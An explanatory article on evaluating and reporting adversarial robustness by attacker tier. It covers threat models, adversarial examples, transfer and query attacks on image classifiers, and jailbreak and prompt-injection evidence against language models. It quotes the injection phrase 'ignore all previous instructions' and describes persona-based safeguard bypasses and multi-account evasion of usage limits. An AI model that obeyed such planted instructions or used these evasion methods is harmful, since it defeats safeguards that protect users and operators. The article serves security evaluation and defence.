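# Reporting adversarial robustness by attacker tier and by risk

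## What a single worst-case number reports, and the complaint against it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning system keeps working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which attackers usually target with adversarial examples, images changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier mislabels them. Attackers target large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. Language models that browse the web or read e-mail also face indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a page or document that the model will process for someone else.

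An evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and may change. In a common one for image classifiers, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 256. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attacked inputs, on which the attacker reaches the goal. An attacker with a hundred tries per input can have a low ASR per attempt but a high ASR per input. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, while a static attack is not adjusted to its target.

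Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the worst-case quantity as an average over test inputs x with correct labels y:

average over (x, y) of [ the largest L(f(x′), y) among all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here f is the classifier, D measures how far the altered input x′ lies from the original, ε is the most change the threat model allows, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expression equals one minus robust accuracy. Evaluators usually can't search every permitted x′, so they run the attacks they have and report the results. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

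Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. An evaluator with the weights runs an attack that follows the model's gradients, the directions in which small changes to the image increase the error fastest, and breaks 45 of the 95. A query attack, which only sends images and watches the outputs, breaks 12, including 9 that the gradient attack also broke. The gradient attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%. Carlini and colleagues ask for a stricter count, in which an image is broken if any attack broke it. That makes 45 + 12 − 9 = 48 broken images, a robust accuracy of 47%, and an ASR of 48/95, about 51%, over the images the classifier had right.

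We can call this classifier A and compare it with a hypothetical classifier B that has the same headline result. The table adds two weaker attackers. A no-box attacker cannot query the target and must develop the attack on a substitute model (a transfer attack). A black-box attacker can also send inputs to the target and see its outputs. The white-box attacker has the weights and knows the defence in full.

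| Attacker | Images broken, classifier A | Images broken, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| No-box | 4 | 40 |
| Black-box | 12 | 43 |
| White-box | 48 | 48 |
| Worst-case robust accuracy | 47% | 47% |

Anyone with a similar model of their own can do serious damage to B, while an attacker needs A's weights to do the same to A. The 47% figure is the same for both, and it doesn't measure the money, time or skill that any of these attacks would take.

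### Why evaluators settled on the worst case

The practice is a response to defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests but later failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. This stops attacks that follow gradients, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker may find them another way. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, all within the threat models the designers had set.

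One of these cases concerns how much computation an attack needs. The defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and the strongest attack its designers tried left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random transformations, which takes little enough computation to do at every step, and accuracy fell to zero. In another case, the designers had claimed 80% accuracy for a new input encoding combined with adversarial training (training the classifier on adversarial examples). An adaptive attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, so the weaker test had overstated robustness and ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

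Athalye and colleagues concluded from this experience that any serious threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. This is well short of full white-box access, since the defender may still keep the weights secret. They also rejected artificial limits on computing power, arguing that a defence is no more robust than another just because generating an adversarial example against it takes ten seconds instead of one. The argument is convincing for a factor of ten but less obviously right for a factor of a billion, and cryptography depends on factors much larger than that.

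Carlini and colleagues argued against testing only attackers who are unaware of the defence. Existing attacks, with their default settings, are tuned to existing defences, so their failure against a new one is weak evidence of robustness. They called resistance to an unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". An earlier paper had included such an attacker, and its authors wrote that they regretted not making clear why they had included it, since others were citing the paper as a precedent. The argument draws on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except an easily replaced secret, such as a key. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold, so the white-box result is the one to report if there is room for only one.

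The same authors allowed for more variety in evaluations than their critics sometimes suggest. They wrote that an evaluation of a spam filter whose model is not directly accessible to attackers will look very different from an evaluation of the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision system. They also accepted that where attack is very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of ordinary accuracy. They therefore considered likelihood and loss in deciding whether to deploy a defence, but not in testing whether it works.

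### The complaint

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues used three case studies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) to argue that the field had been measuring resistance to attackers who hardly exist. Several of them worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence.

At Facebook, the classifier that inspects the content of a post is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The earlier layers look for automation, fake or compromised accounts, and patterns of activity that ordinary users do not show. An attacker who sends thousands of test queries, as many black-box attacks require, runs into the automation layer first. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post at different times. The case shows that a classifier's robust accuracy is not the same as the system's, but it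 does not show how large the difference is, because Apruzzese and colleagues gave no rates for how much each layer stops. A system can also do worse than its classifier's worst-case figure. They cite an attack on the image-scaling step before a classifier, in which the attacker succeeded even though the classifier correctly labelled the picture it received.

The phishing study comes closest to direct observation of attackers. In July 2022, a commercial detector that compares screenshots of web pages with known brands analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. Of the pages imitating the 40 most targeted domains, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the study's authors went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then looked for what had made the detector uncertain. They found altered styling of the company name (25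 pages), blurred logos (23), cropping (20), missing company names (16) and similar tricks, some of which phishers have used for decades. They found no evidence that the attackers had used gradients.

The sample is limited because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack would aim to make the detector confidently wrong, and a page that did so would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out gradient methods with certainty, since a page made by optimisation can look like one made by guesswork.

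The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors while keeping the pages' appearance. Four teams managed all seventy evasions, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had sent. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42. A single person in third place needed 608 queries and was finished by day 12. The team in fourth place sent 9,982, apparently by automation and with little human effort. The winners therefore sent the fewest queries but quite possibly spent more working time than most of the others, although 42 days overstates their labour because they deliberately waited to see what others did. A query count therefore cannot stand in for the overall cost of an attack, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the worst-case figure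 with a price.

Apruzzese and colleagues then counted what researchers had been studying. They found 88 relevant papers at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021:

- 89% considered only deep learning;
- 63% ran their evaluations on images, against 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection;
- 20% experimented on real machine learning systems;
- 27% did not mention economics at all, and those that did measure cost often left out human time and expertise.

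Apruzzese and colleagues proposed building cost into the threat model. The designer estimates an attack's likelihood by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost, then combines that likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do to get the risk. The designer adopts a countermeasure if its cost is acceptable given that risk. Apruzzese and colleagues considered testing against attackers with perfect knowledge appropriate in research, but argued that companies pay for security evaluations and reasonably spend first on the common threats.

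### How much access attackers have

If white-box attackers are rare, one reason could be that few outsiders can access a model's internals. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed practitioners between April and July 2023 with an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions. They recruited participants through social media, professional Slack groups and direct messages. Of the 271 who took part, 201 answered every question. The key questions were whether a third party, meaning anyone outside the company and its clients, could access the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

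In 4.1% of the sample, or about eleven respondents, outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. Outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion in 34.6%. Most commonly, they had access to queries and outputs (32.8%) or no access at all (25.1%). Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible somewhere in practice, and that researchers tended to assume attackers had more access than they usually do.

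They also asked how many queries an outsider could send, and compared the answers with what eleven published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents whose limit falls here | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most of the attacks fall in a range that practitioners reported less often than any other except the highest. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The last three rows add up to about 24% of the sample, all of whom would permit any of the eight attacks in the 100-to-1,000 range. Grosse and colleagues also warned that an operator can change a query limit at any time, and that security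 assessments should not rely on it.

The 4.1% needs similar care because it is a share of respondents' systems, not of attacks. It covers only access through channels the respondents knew of, which excludes theft and leaks. Also, 48.1% of the sample said they fine-tuned third-party models. Where the original model is public, an attacker without the target's weights may still have a closely related model to practise on. The sample leaned towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the figures describe the conventional machine learning of 2023 much better than today's language model products.

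### Attacks nobody noticed

Both studies depend on what defenders can see. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failure reports and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but a detector does not report the evasions that succeed against it. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack, but discarded the question because the answers clustered around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100 in a way that suggested guesswork. Even the people running the systems may not know the rate of undetected attacks.

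A second difficulty, which better detection would not remove, is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, made this point in a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues: plenty of more common attacks already get past detection, so why give priority to this one? His argument seems right for this year's budget but shaky as a forecast, because a defender who blocks the blurred logos changes which method is easiest. Berlin added that the optimisation in an adversarial attack is easy, and the hard part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious traces. If so, these attacks could quickly become easier to carry out once someone has built and shared the tool.

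Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows simple attacks again. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with two other sources, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, typically some version of "ignore all previous instructions". In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and was around 1% or less when the page kept its structure. Site owners trying to keep AI crawlers off their content wrote many of these instructions, and calling them attackers is a stretch. A similar Google scan, published in April 2026, found pranks, search-engine manipulation and a few crude attempts at theft or sabotage, but no sign of large-scale use by attackers of the advanced methods in published research.

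Both scans, however, began by matching known phrases, so they would have missed an injection optimised into unusual wording or apparent gibberish. Google acknowledged this limitation for uncommon patterns. Such a search will find simple attacks whether or not sophisticated ones exist, so its results are weak evidence either way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese for this and adds no independent observation.

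Attacks have become easier to carry out. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expected both scale and sophistication to grow as attackers automate their work with AI agents. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers getting past a model's safeguards simply by inventing a persona, such as a security expert auditing a router. It also describes one group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws, and others cycling through automatically registered accounts to escape usage limits. A limit of 100 queries per account does little to restrict an attacker with a thousand accounts.

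An attacker's access can also change. Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed state-grade hacking groups attacking frontier models directly, but that private companies were frequently trying to extract its models by querying them. An attacker who succeeds in copying a model can use the copy to prepare transfer attacks, and so moves part of the way from black-box towards white-box access without breaking into any system. The complaint therefore still describes the attacks that defenders catch, but it is a weaker guide than it was in 2022 to what an ordinary attacker could do.

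### Two proposals that need not go together

The same complaint is often used to argue for two different reforms. The more modest is to report by tier, which means testing the system separately against attackers with different knowledge and access and publishing every result. In the invented example, the whole table would replace the 47%. The table keeps the white-box row, so it still includes everything Athalye and Carlini asked for, and the evaluator can make the attack in each row as adaptive as that attacker's knowledge allows. One precedent, singled out by Apruzzese and colleagues, is an evaluation of a website-fingerprinting system that began with attackers unaware of the system and then raised their knowledge and abilities in steps. Another precedent, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), responds to the objection that real attackers do not compute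 gradients. It adds a measurement against a modelled attacker who runs much the same search but picks changes at random.

A more ambitious reform is to weight each tier by its share of the expected attacks, or of the expected loss, and combine the results. Suppose 90% of attacks come from no-box attackers, 9% from black-box and 1% from white-box. An average attack then breaks about 5 images in 100 on classifier A and about 40 on B. The worst-case figure shows none of this difference. But if the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, the result for A rises from 5 to nearly 19 without any new measurement of the classifier. The weights have to come from evidence about attackers, which so far covers only the attacks that somebody noticed.

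Someone who doubts those weights can still accept the tiers and let readers supply their own weights. Conversely, a company could use likelihood and loss to decide which systems to defend, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, and then judge each defence by a single white-box figure.

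## Defining the attacker tiers

Grading attackers by what they know is an old idea in this field. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used it to test classifiers that detect malware in PDF files. They listed what an attacker might know: some or all of the training data, the features (how the system turns a file into numbers), the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and the system's decisions on inputs the attacker chooses. They then tested an attacker with perfect knowledge, who had the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, and one with limited knowledge, who lacked the trained model and its training data. The second attacker has to collect similar files elsewhere, train a substitute classifier (a surrogate) on them and use it to mount a transfer attack. If this attacker can query the target, they can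 label the files with the target's decisions so that the surrogate imitates it more closely.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) credits this work and uses three attacker levels to test ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.

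Grading attackers by knowledge makes some tests unnecessary. A detector that misses a zero-knowledge attack will also miss better-informed ones, and if a perfect-knowledge attack fails, a limited-knowledge attack should fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. This happened with a detector that caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks on handwritten digits but no perfect-knowledge ones. However, a failed perfect-knowledge attack is weaker evidence than this reasoning suggests, since Athalye and colleagues broke defences that had relied on spoiling gradients.

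"Zero knowledge" has two meanings in this literature. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know about the detector. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses the term for an attacker who knows almost nothing about the features, the algorithm or the training data, but can query the system and learn from its answers. It adds that even this attacker always knows something. Someone attacking a malware detector must know whether it analyzes a program's code or its behavior when run, because adding code that never executes has no effect on a detector that analyzes behavior. Likewise, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its training data consists of pictures of animals.

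### What "grey-box" can mean

Biggio and Roli matched perfect, limited and zero knowledge to the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box. Vassilev still used these labels in a 2025 presentation for NIST, the US standards agency. Grey-box causes the most trouble because an attacker's knowledge can be partial in many ways.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) defends classifiers by cropping, compressing or rebuilding each image before classification. Its grey-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defence. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) also cleans up images before classification, using a separate neural network. Its grey-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence except the defence's trained parameters. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using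 Pre-trained Model* (2023), the attacker lacks a secret key, as in cryptography. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attacker who tampers with a model already in use and needs to know only its architecture beforehand.

| "Grey-box" in | Architecture | Training data | Weights | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Known | Not stated | Known | Unaware of it |
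| Meng and Chen | Known | Known | Known for the classifier, not for the defence | Design known |
| *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense* | Known | Known | Only those of public pre-trained models | Mechanism known, key secret |
| *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack* | Known | Not required | Unknown in advance | Not stated |

Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of grey-box attacks, and Meng and Chen reported 80% accuracy under grey-box attack, but the two papers use "grey-box" for different attackers. Guo's attacker doesn't know the defence exists, while Meng and Chen's knows how it works. Guo's grey-box attacker is much closer to the attacker that Meng and Chen call black-box, who also has the classifier's weights.

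Tier labels have also changed meaning when one paper cites another. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites Carlini and Wagner for a limited-knowledge attacker who has the weights but is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner's own limited-knowledge attacker knows about the defence but lacks its parameters, which is nearly the reverse. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) had already complained that researchers used "black box" inconsistently, and asked them to specify how much access they allow. Each tier likewise needs a list of what the attacker has and lacks, with the label as shorthand at most.

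### Taking the labels apart

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, made such a list for attackers who lack the weights. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) They collected 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four properties of the attacker:

- **Interactive queries.** The attacker either can or cannot test inputs on the target before the real attack. A malware author aiming at a company's private scanner may have no way to do so.
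- **Detail of feedback.** The target may return only a label, scores for the few likeliest labels, or scores for all of them.
- **Quality of the attacker's own data.** The data may come from the same distribution as the target's training data, overlap with it partly, or not overlap at all.
- **Quantity of that data.** The attacker either has enough to train a good surrogate or does not.

Pre-trained models complicate the last two properties. An attacker who has no data like the target's can still get much of the benefit of such data by downloading a public model trained on it. Suya and colleagues therefore recorded the use of pre-trained models separately.

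Feedback matters only to an attacker who can query, so the first two properties give four combinations, and the whole scheme has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells. For twelve of them, Suya and colleagues knew of no published attack designed for that attacker. For example, nobody had studied attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. Suya and colleagues considered this perhaps the most realistic case, since anyone can gather loosely related images from the internet. Only one attack was designed for attackers who see scores for only the most likely labels, although commercial services often return scores in that form.

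If an evaluator defines a tier that falls in an empty cell, they will test it with attacks developed for some other attacker, and the system will probably look more robust than it is. Suya and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted a strong attack to the case where the target reveals the score of its top label. Their attack beat the previous best method for that case but did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it, so the better-informed attacker cannot be weaker. The result reflects how little researchers had studied that case. An evaluator can avoid the problem by letting each tier use every attack available to a less-informed tier.

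The scheme omits the number of queries an attacker can make and the attacker's knowledge of the defence, both of which a tiered report needs. It records only whether the attacker can make queries, although Suya and colleagues noted that rate limits, fees and the fear of raising suspicion often restrict their number.

### Why one ladder cannot rank every attacker

*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) shows when attacker tiers can legitimately be numbered in order of strength. It represents each kind of knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary device that the attacker can consult. One oracle returns the target's label for any image submitted, another returns the target's scores, and another returns its architecture. An oracle can also keep count of how many queries the attacker has left. Oracle A dominates oracle B if some efficient procedure can always compute B's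 answer from A's.

Several rankings follow from this definition:

- Scores dominate labels, because the label is whichever class has the highest score. The reverse fails, because two models can give an image the same label with different scores, and labels alone would not tell them apart.
- The exact architecture dominates a list of candidate architectures that includes it. Someone with only the list would have to guess.
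- The weights dominate both the scores and the architecture. Their holder can run the model privately on any image and see how the model is built.

Knowing a model's scores does not rank above or below knowing its exact architecture. An attacker who has the architecture but not the weights can't tell how the model scores a particular image. The scores don't identify the architecture either, because models with different architectures can compute the same function. This kind of ordering, in which some pairs are unranked, is called a partial order.

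The published definitions of "grey-box" also include two attackers that cannot be ranked, because each knows something the other does not. Guo's attacker has the weights but does not know about the defence. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes Zheng and Hong's version, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the defence strategy but not the parameters.

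For a more everyday example, suppose a company runs a filter to block banned images, and two people want to get past it. A customer can submit 1,000 images and see which ones the filter blocks, but knows nothing about how it works. A former engineer knows the architecture and kept a copy of the training data, but no longer has an account. The customer can check that an altered image gets through before relying on it. The engineer can't test images on the real filter, but can train a close copy and attack it as often as necessary. Which attacker does more damage depends on the filter. If attacks on the copy usually work on the original, the engineer is more dangerous. If training the same architecture twice gives models with quite different weaknesses, the customer may be.

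Fenaux and Kerschbaum's order compares information, not harm, and it is strict about what counts as having information. For most models, no finite number of queries is certain to reveal the exact weights, so query access never dominates the weights. But an approximate copy may be good enough for an attack. Their review of published results also suggests this, since on one set of undefended classifiers, attackers with only surrogates came within about 7 percentage points of those with the weights.

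Most of these surrogate attacks relied on inside knowledge of the defender's training procedure, and the papers generally did not state this as an assumption. None of the 83 papers Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered gave the attacker any information about a defence. A tier definition should explicitly list the attacker's knowledge of both the training procedure and any defence, since the literature often leaves them out.

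### Hosted language models

The labels also apply to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which studies attacks on language model defences, divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's logits (its numerical scores for each possible next piece of text) or only the text itself. But when a provider keeps a model on its own servers, nearly all outside attackers have the same text-only access, so someone who pastes in a prompt from a forum and a professional who spends a month on the problem would both be black-box attackers.

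Published definitions of a black-box attacker differ on how many attempts the attacker gets. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) allows the attacker to submit a single prompt and see the response, and it excludes attacks that adapt over several turns. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) allows the attacker to revise prompts repeatedly in response to the model's refusals and to practise on surrogate models. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, an attacker with one prompt would succeed 1% of the time, and an attacker with a hundred would succeed 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the time. Both figures would be correct black-box results for the same model, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better still.

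*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same capabilities and the same number of queries to the target, because queries cost money and a run of suspicious ones may get the attacker noticed. A tier for a hosted model should similarly state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they may revise a prompt after seeing the response.

Skill is harder to write into a definition. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes human red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but notes that their skill varies. Its threat model gives every attacker ample computing power, because the aim is to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. That suits a worst-case figure, but it doesn't help to separate a novice from an expert with the same account. A log shows how many prompts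 someone sent, but not how good that person was at writing them. An evaluator could use a stand-in for skill, such as whether the tester has previously broken a named reference model within a fixed number of hours, or could award points for expertise, as product certification schemes do. Either way, the boundary between novice and expert will shift, since a novice can now have a language model write and revise the prompts.

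If the provider has built its service on a model whose weights are public, an attacker should count as having more than text-only access.

### Four tiers for an image-moderation filter

The company with the image filter can serve as an example. Users upload images and the filter answers "allowed" or "blocked", with no score. The filter compresses each image as a defence, then passes it to a classifier. In every tier, the attacker wants to get a banned image through while people can still recognise what it shows, and the tiers differ only in the attacker's knowledge and access.

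| Tier | What the attacker has | Test of membership |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared tricks | Methods already in circulation, and no queries | Did the attacker take the method ready-made from a source available on the evaluation date, and get no decision from the filter before the attack? |
| 2. 1,000 queries | Everything in tier 1, up to 1,000 decisions from the filter, and any surrogate trained on the attacker's own data | Did all the attacker's accounts and helpers together receive at most 1,000 decisions, with no unpublished information about the filter? |
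| 3. Known design | Everything in tier 2, plus the architecture, training data, training procedure and design of the defence | Could the attacker retrain the filter by following the company's own recipe, without having the trained weights? |
| 4. Full weights | Everything in tier 3, plus the trained weights and the code of the defence | Can the attacker run the deployed filter on a private machine and get the same answer for every image? |

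An attacker belongs to the lowest tier that includes everything the attacker has. Each tier contains the one below it, so this rule always gives one answer. It turns the partial order into a single ranking but overestimates some attackers. The former engineer with no account goes into tier 3, although tier 3 also allows 1,000 queries. Someone who knows only the architecture also goes into tier 3. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack* points out that attackers can often learn the architecture without breaking into anything. The training data is usually much harder to get.

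The overestimate is worst for an attacker with no inside information who has sent 5,000 queries through a group of accounts. Tiers 2 and 3 both stop at 1,000 queries, so this attacker falls into tier 4, where having the weights allows unlimited private queries. If the company sees many such attackers, it should add a tier with, say, 100,000 queries and no inside knowledge. The new tier would rank neither above nor below tier 3, so the report would have to show a branch.

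Some borderline cases need to be settled in advance. A user who alters a blocked image and tries again belongs to tier 2 from the second attempt, because the user has already received a decision. An attacker who trains an imitation of the filter on 1,000 of its decisions also stays in tier 2, because the imitation uses only what that tier allows. Anything the company publishes counts as known in every tier, so if its engineers name the architecture in a blog post, a tier 1 attacker is assumed to know it.

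The definition of tier 1 needs a date because the tricks attackers share change over time. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers in 2005 began putting their text inside images to get past filters that read only text, and how others added random noise once defenders learned to read the images. They also describe phishing kits, which let people with little skill run attacks that someone else automated. Similarly, someone with the filter's weights could find an alteration that gets most banned images through and post it online. Anyone who copied it would be a tier 1 attacker, although developing it took tier 4 access. The evaluator's list of shared tricks would then be out of date, even though the filter had not changed.

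Tier 4 is the white-box case. Attackers are not very likely to obtain the trained parameters, but *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, still uses this case as a reference point for the other levels.

An evaluator can place testers in a tier by controlling what they receive. Sorting real attackers into tiers is harder. The company can use its logs to count the decisions an attacker received, provided it can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. But when a banned image gets through, the company may not be able to tell from the image whether the uploader had the training data.

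## Testing each tier with attacks that belong to it

An evaluator fills one row of a tiered report by picking the strongest attacks the tier allows, adapting them to the defence, fixing the budget, and counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it. For example, tier 2 attacks on the image-moderation filter may use surrogate models and up to 1,000 of the filter's decisions, but no inside information.

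Choosing the strongest attack means using everything the tier provides. Suya and colleagues give an example in their *SoK* on black-box attacks. The original evaluation of ODS-RGF, a query attack, let it use surrogates but compared it with the Square attack, a random search that uses none. With four surrogates, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries per image on average, against 2,317 for Square. Suya and colleagues then gave Square the surrogates too, by first trying images that fooled the surrogates and running Square only where those failed. This version needed 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%. An evaluator who relied on ODS-RGF would have overstated the number of queries this attacker needs by a factor of about ten.

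Carlini and colleagues warn that several nearly identical attacks are little more useful than one. They also warn that an attack used to train a defence is a poor test of it, because the defence may have learned to resist only that attack.

Adapting an attack means using whatever this tier's attacker knows about the defence, and even knowing only whether the target has one can matter. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks in a study of 181 image classifiers. The attacks did more damage to a defended target when the surrogate was defended as well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, even the least effective defended surrogate reduced defended targets' accuracy by an average of 4.61 points more than undefended surrogates did. On ImageNet, which has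 larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the average difference was 1.71 points. In the worst case, though, testing with undefended surrogates alone understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of 3.73. Undefended surrogates worked better against undefended targets, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence should try both kinds, and so should the evaluator.

The report needs to state whether the budget of decisions applies to each image or to the whole batch. If the evaluator tests 100 banned images, allowing 1,000 decisions for each represents an attacker determined to get one picture through, while allowing ten for each represents an attacker who has 1,000 decisions in total and wants to upload all 100. These two budgets could give quite different figures.

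Computation on the attacker's own computer needs a limit too. Researchers usually stop transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10, or 40 for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Suya and colleagues let one such attack run past 40 steps, and its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Even with the extra steps, it took less time than another attack needed for its first 40. Suya and colleagues recommend giving attacks equal running time instead of equal steps, and running them until their success rates level off.

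More steps do not always help, however. Against one adversarially trained classifier, success peaked at around ten steps, while the attack's score on the surrogate kept improving. A no-box attacker can't see that peak, so an evaluator who picks the best step from the target's outputs has used information that the tier excludes. The evaluator therefore has to set the stopping rule from the surrogates before the test.

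### Taking the worst result for each input

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called the last step attack bundling. His example has two images and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Broken | Not broken | Broken |
| Image 2 | Not broken | Broken | Broken |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Many papers report only the success rate of the best single attack, which is 50% here, although an attacker who can try both attacks will break both images. The error can be much larger. With 100 images and 100 attacks that each break a different image, the best single attack breaks 1% of the images and the bundle of all 100 attacks breaks 100%.

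Bundling assumes that the attacker can find out which version works. An attacker with the weights can do this by running every version on a private copy of the model. A tier 2 attacker can do it too, but each trial uses one of the 1,000 decisions. A tier 1 attacker gets no decisions before the attack. Goodfellow suggests that such an attacker choose, for each image, the version that fools the most surrogates, in the hope that it also fools the target.

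If the evaluator instead combines the tier 1 attacks using the filter's own answers, the result describes an attacker who uploads every version at once and needs only one to get through. That may describe a spammer, but not someone who gets a single chance. The report should give whichever figure fits the attacker, or both. Against a randomised defence, a version that gets through once may fail the next time, so Goodfellow proposes choosing the version that does best on average over repeated trials.

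### When the better-informed attacker does worse

A black-box attack should never break more images than a white-box attack with the same budget, because the white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge. If it does, the white-box test was too weak. Athalye and colleagues list this among the signs that a defence only makes gradients less useful to the attacker. Other signs are that a single large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial examples the gradient search missed, and that the attack still fails on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them.

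Carlini and colleagues apply the check to individual images as well as to totals. A gradient-free attack should break very few images that a gradient attack misses. For classifier A, the totals look fine, but the gradient attack missed three of the images that the query attack broke. Three images in 95 is too few to be worrying, but it shows that the gradient attack did not find every image that could be broken.

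Combining attacks can hide a weak gradient attack. The white-box row should include every attack from the rows below it, but this means the white-box attacker will always appear at least as strong as the others, even if the gradient attack performed badly. The evaluator therefore has to compare the attacks separately before combining them. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for image classifiers, combines white-box and black-box attacks in its standard test. Its software also flags results that may be unreliable, and the organisers then run further adaptive attacks.

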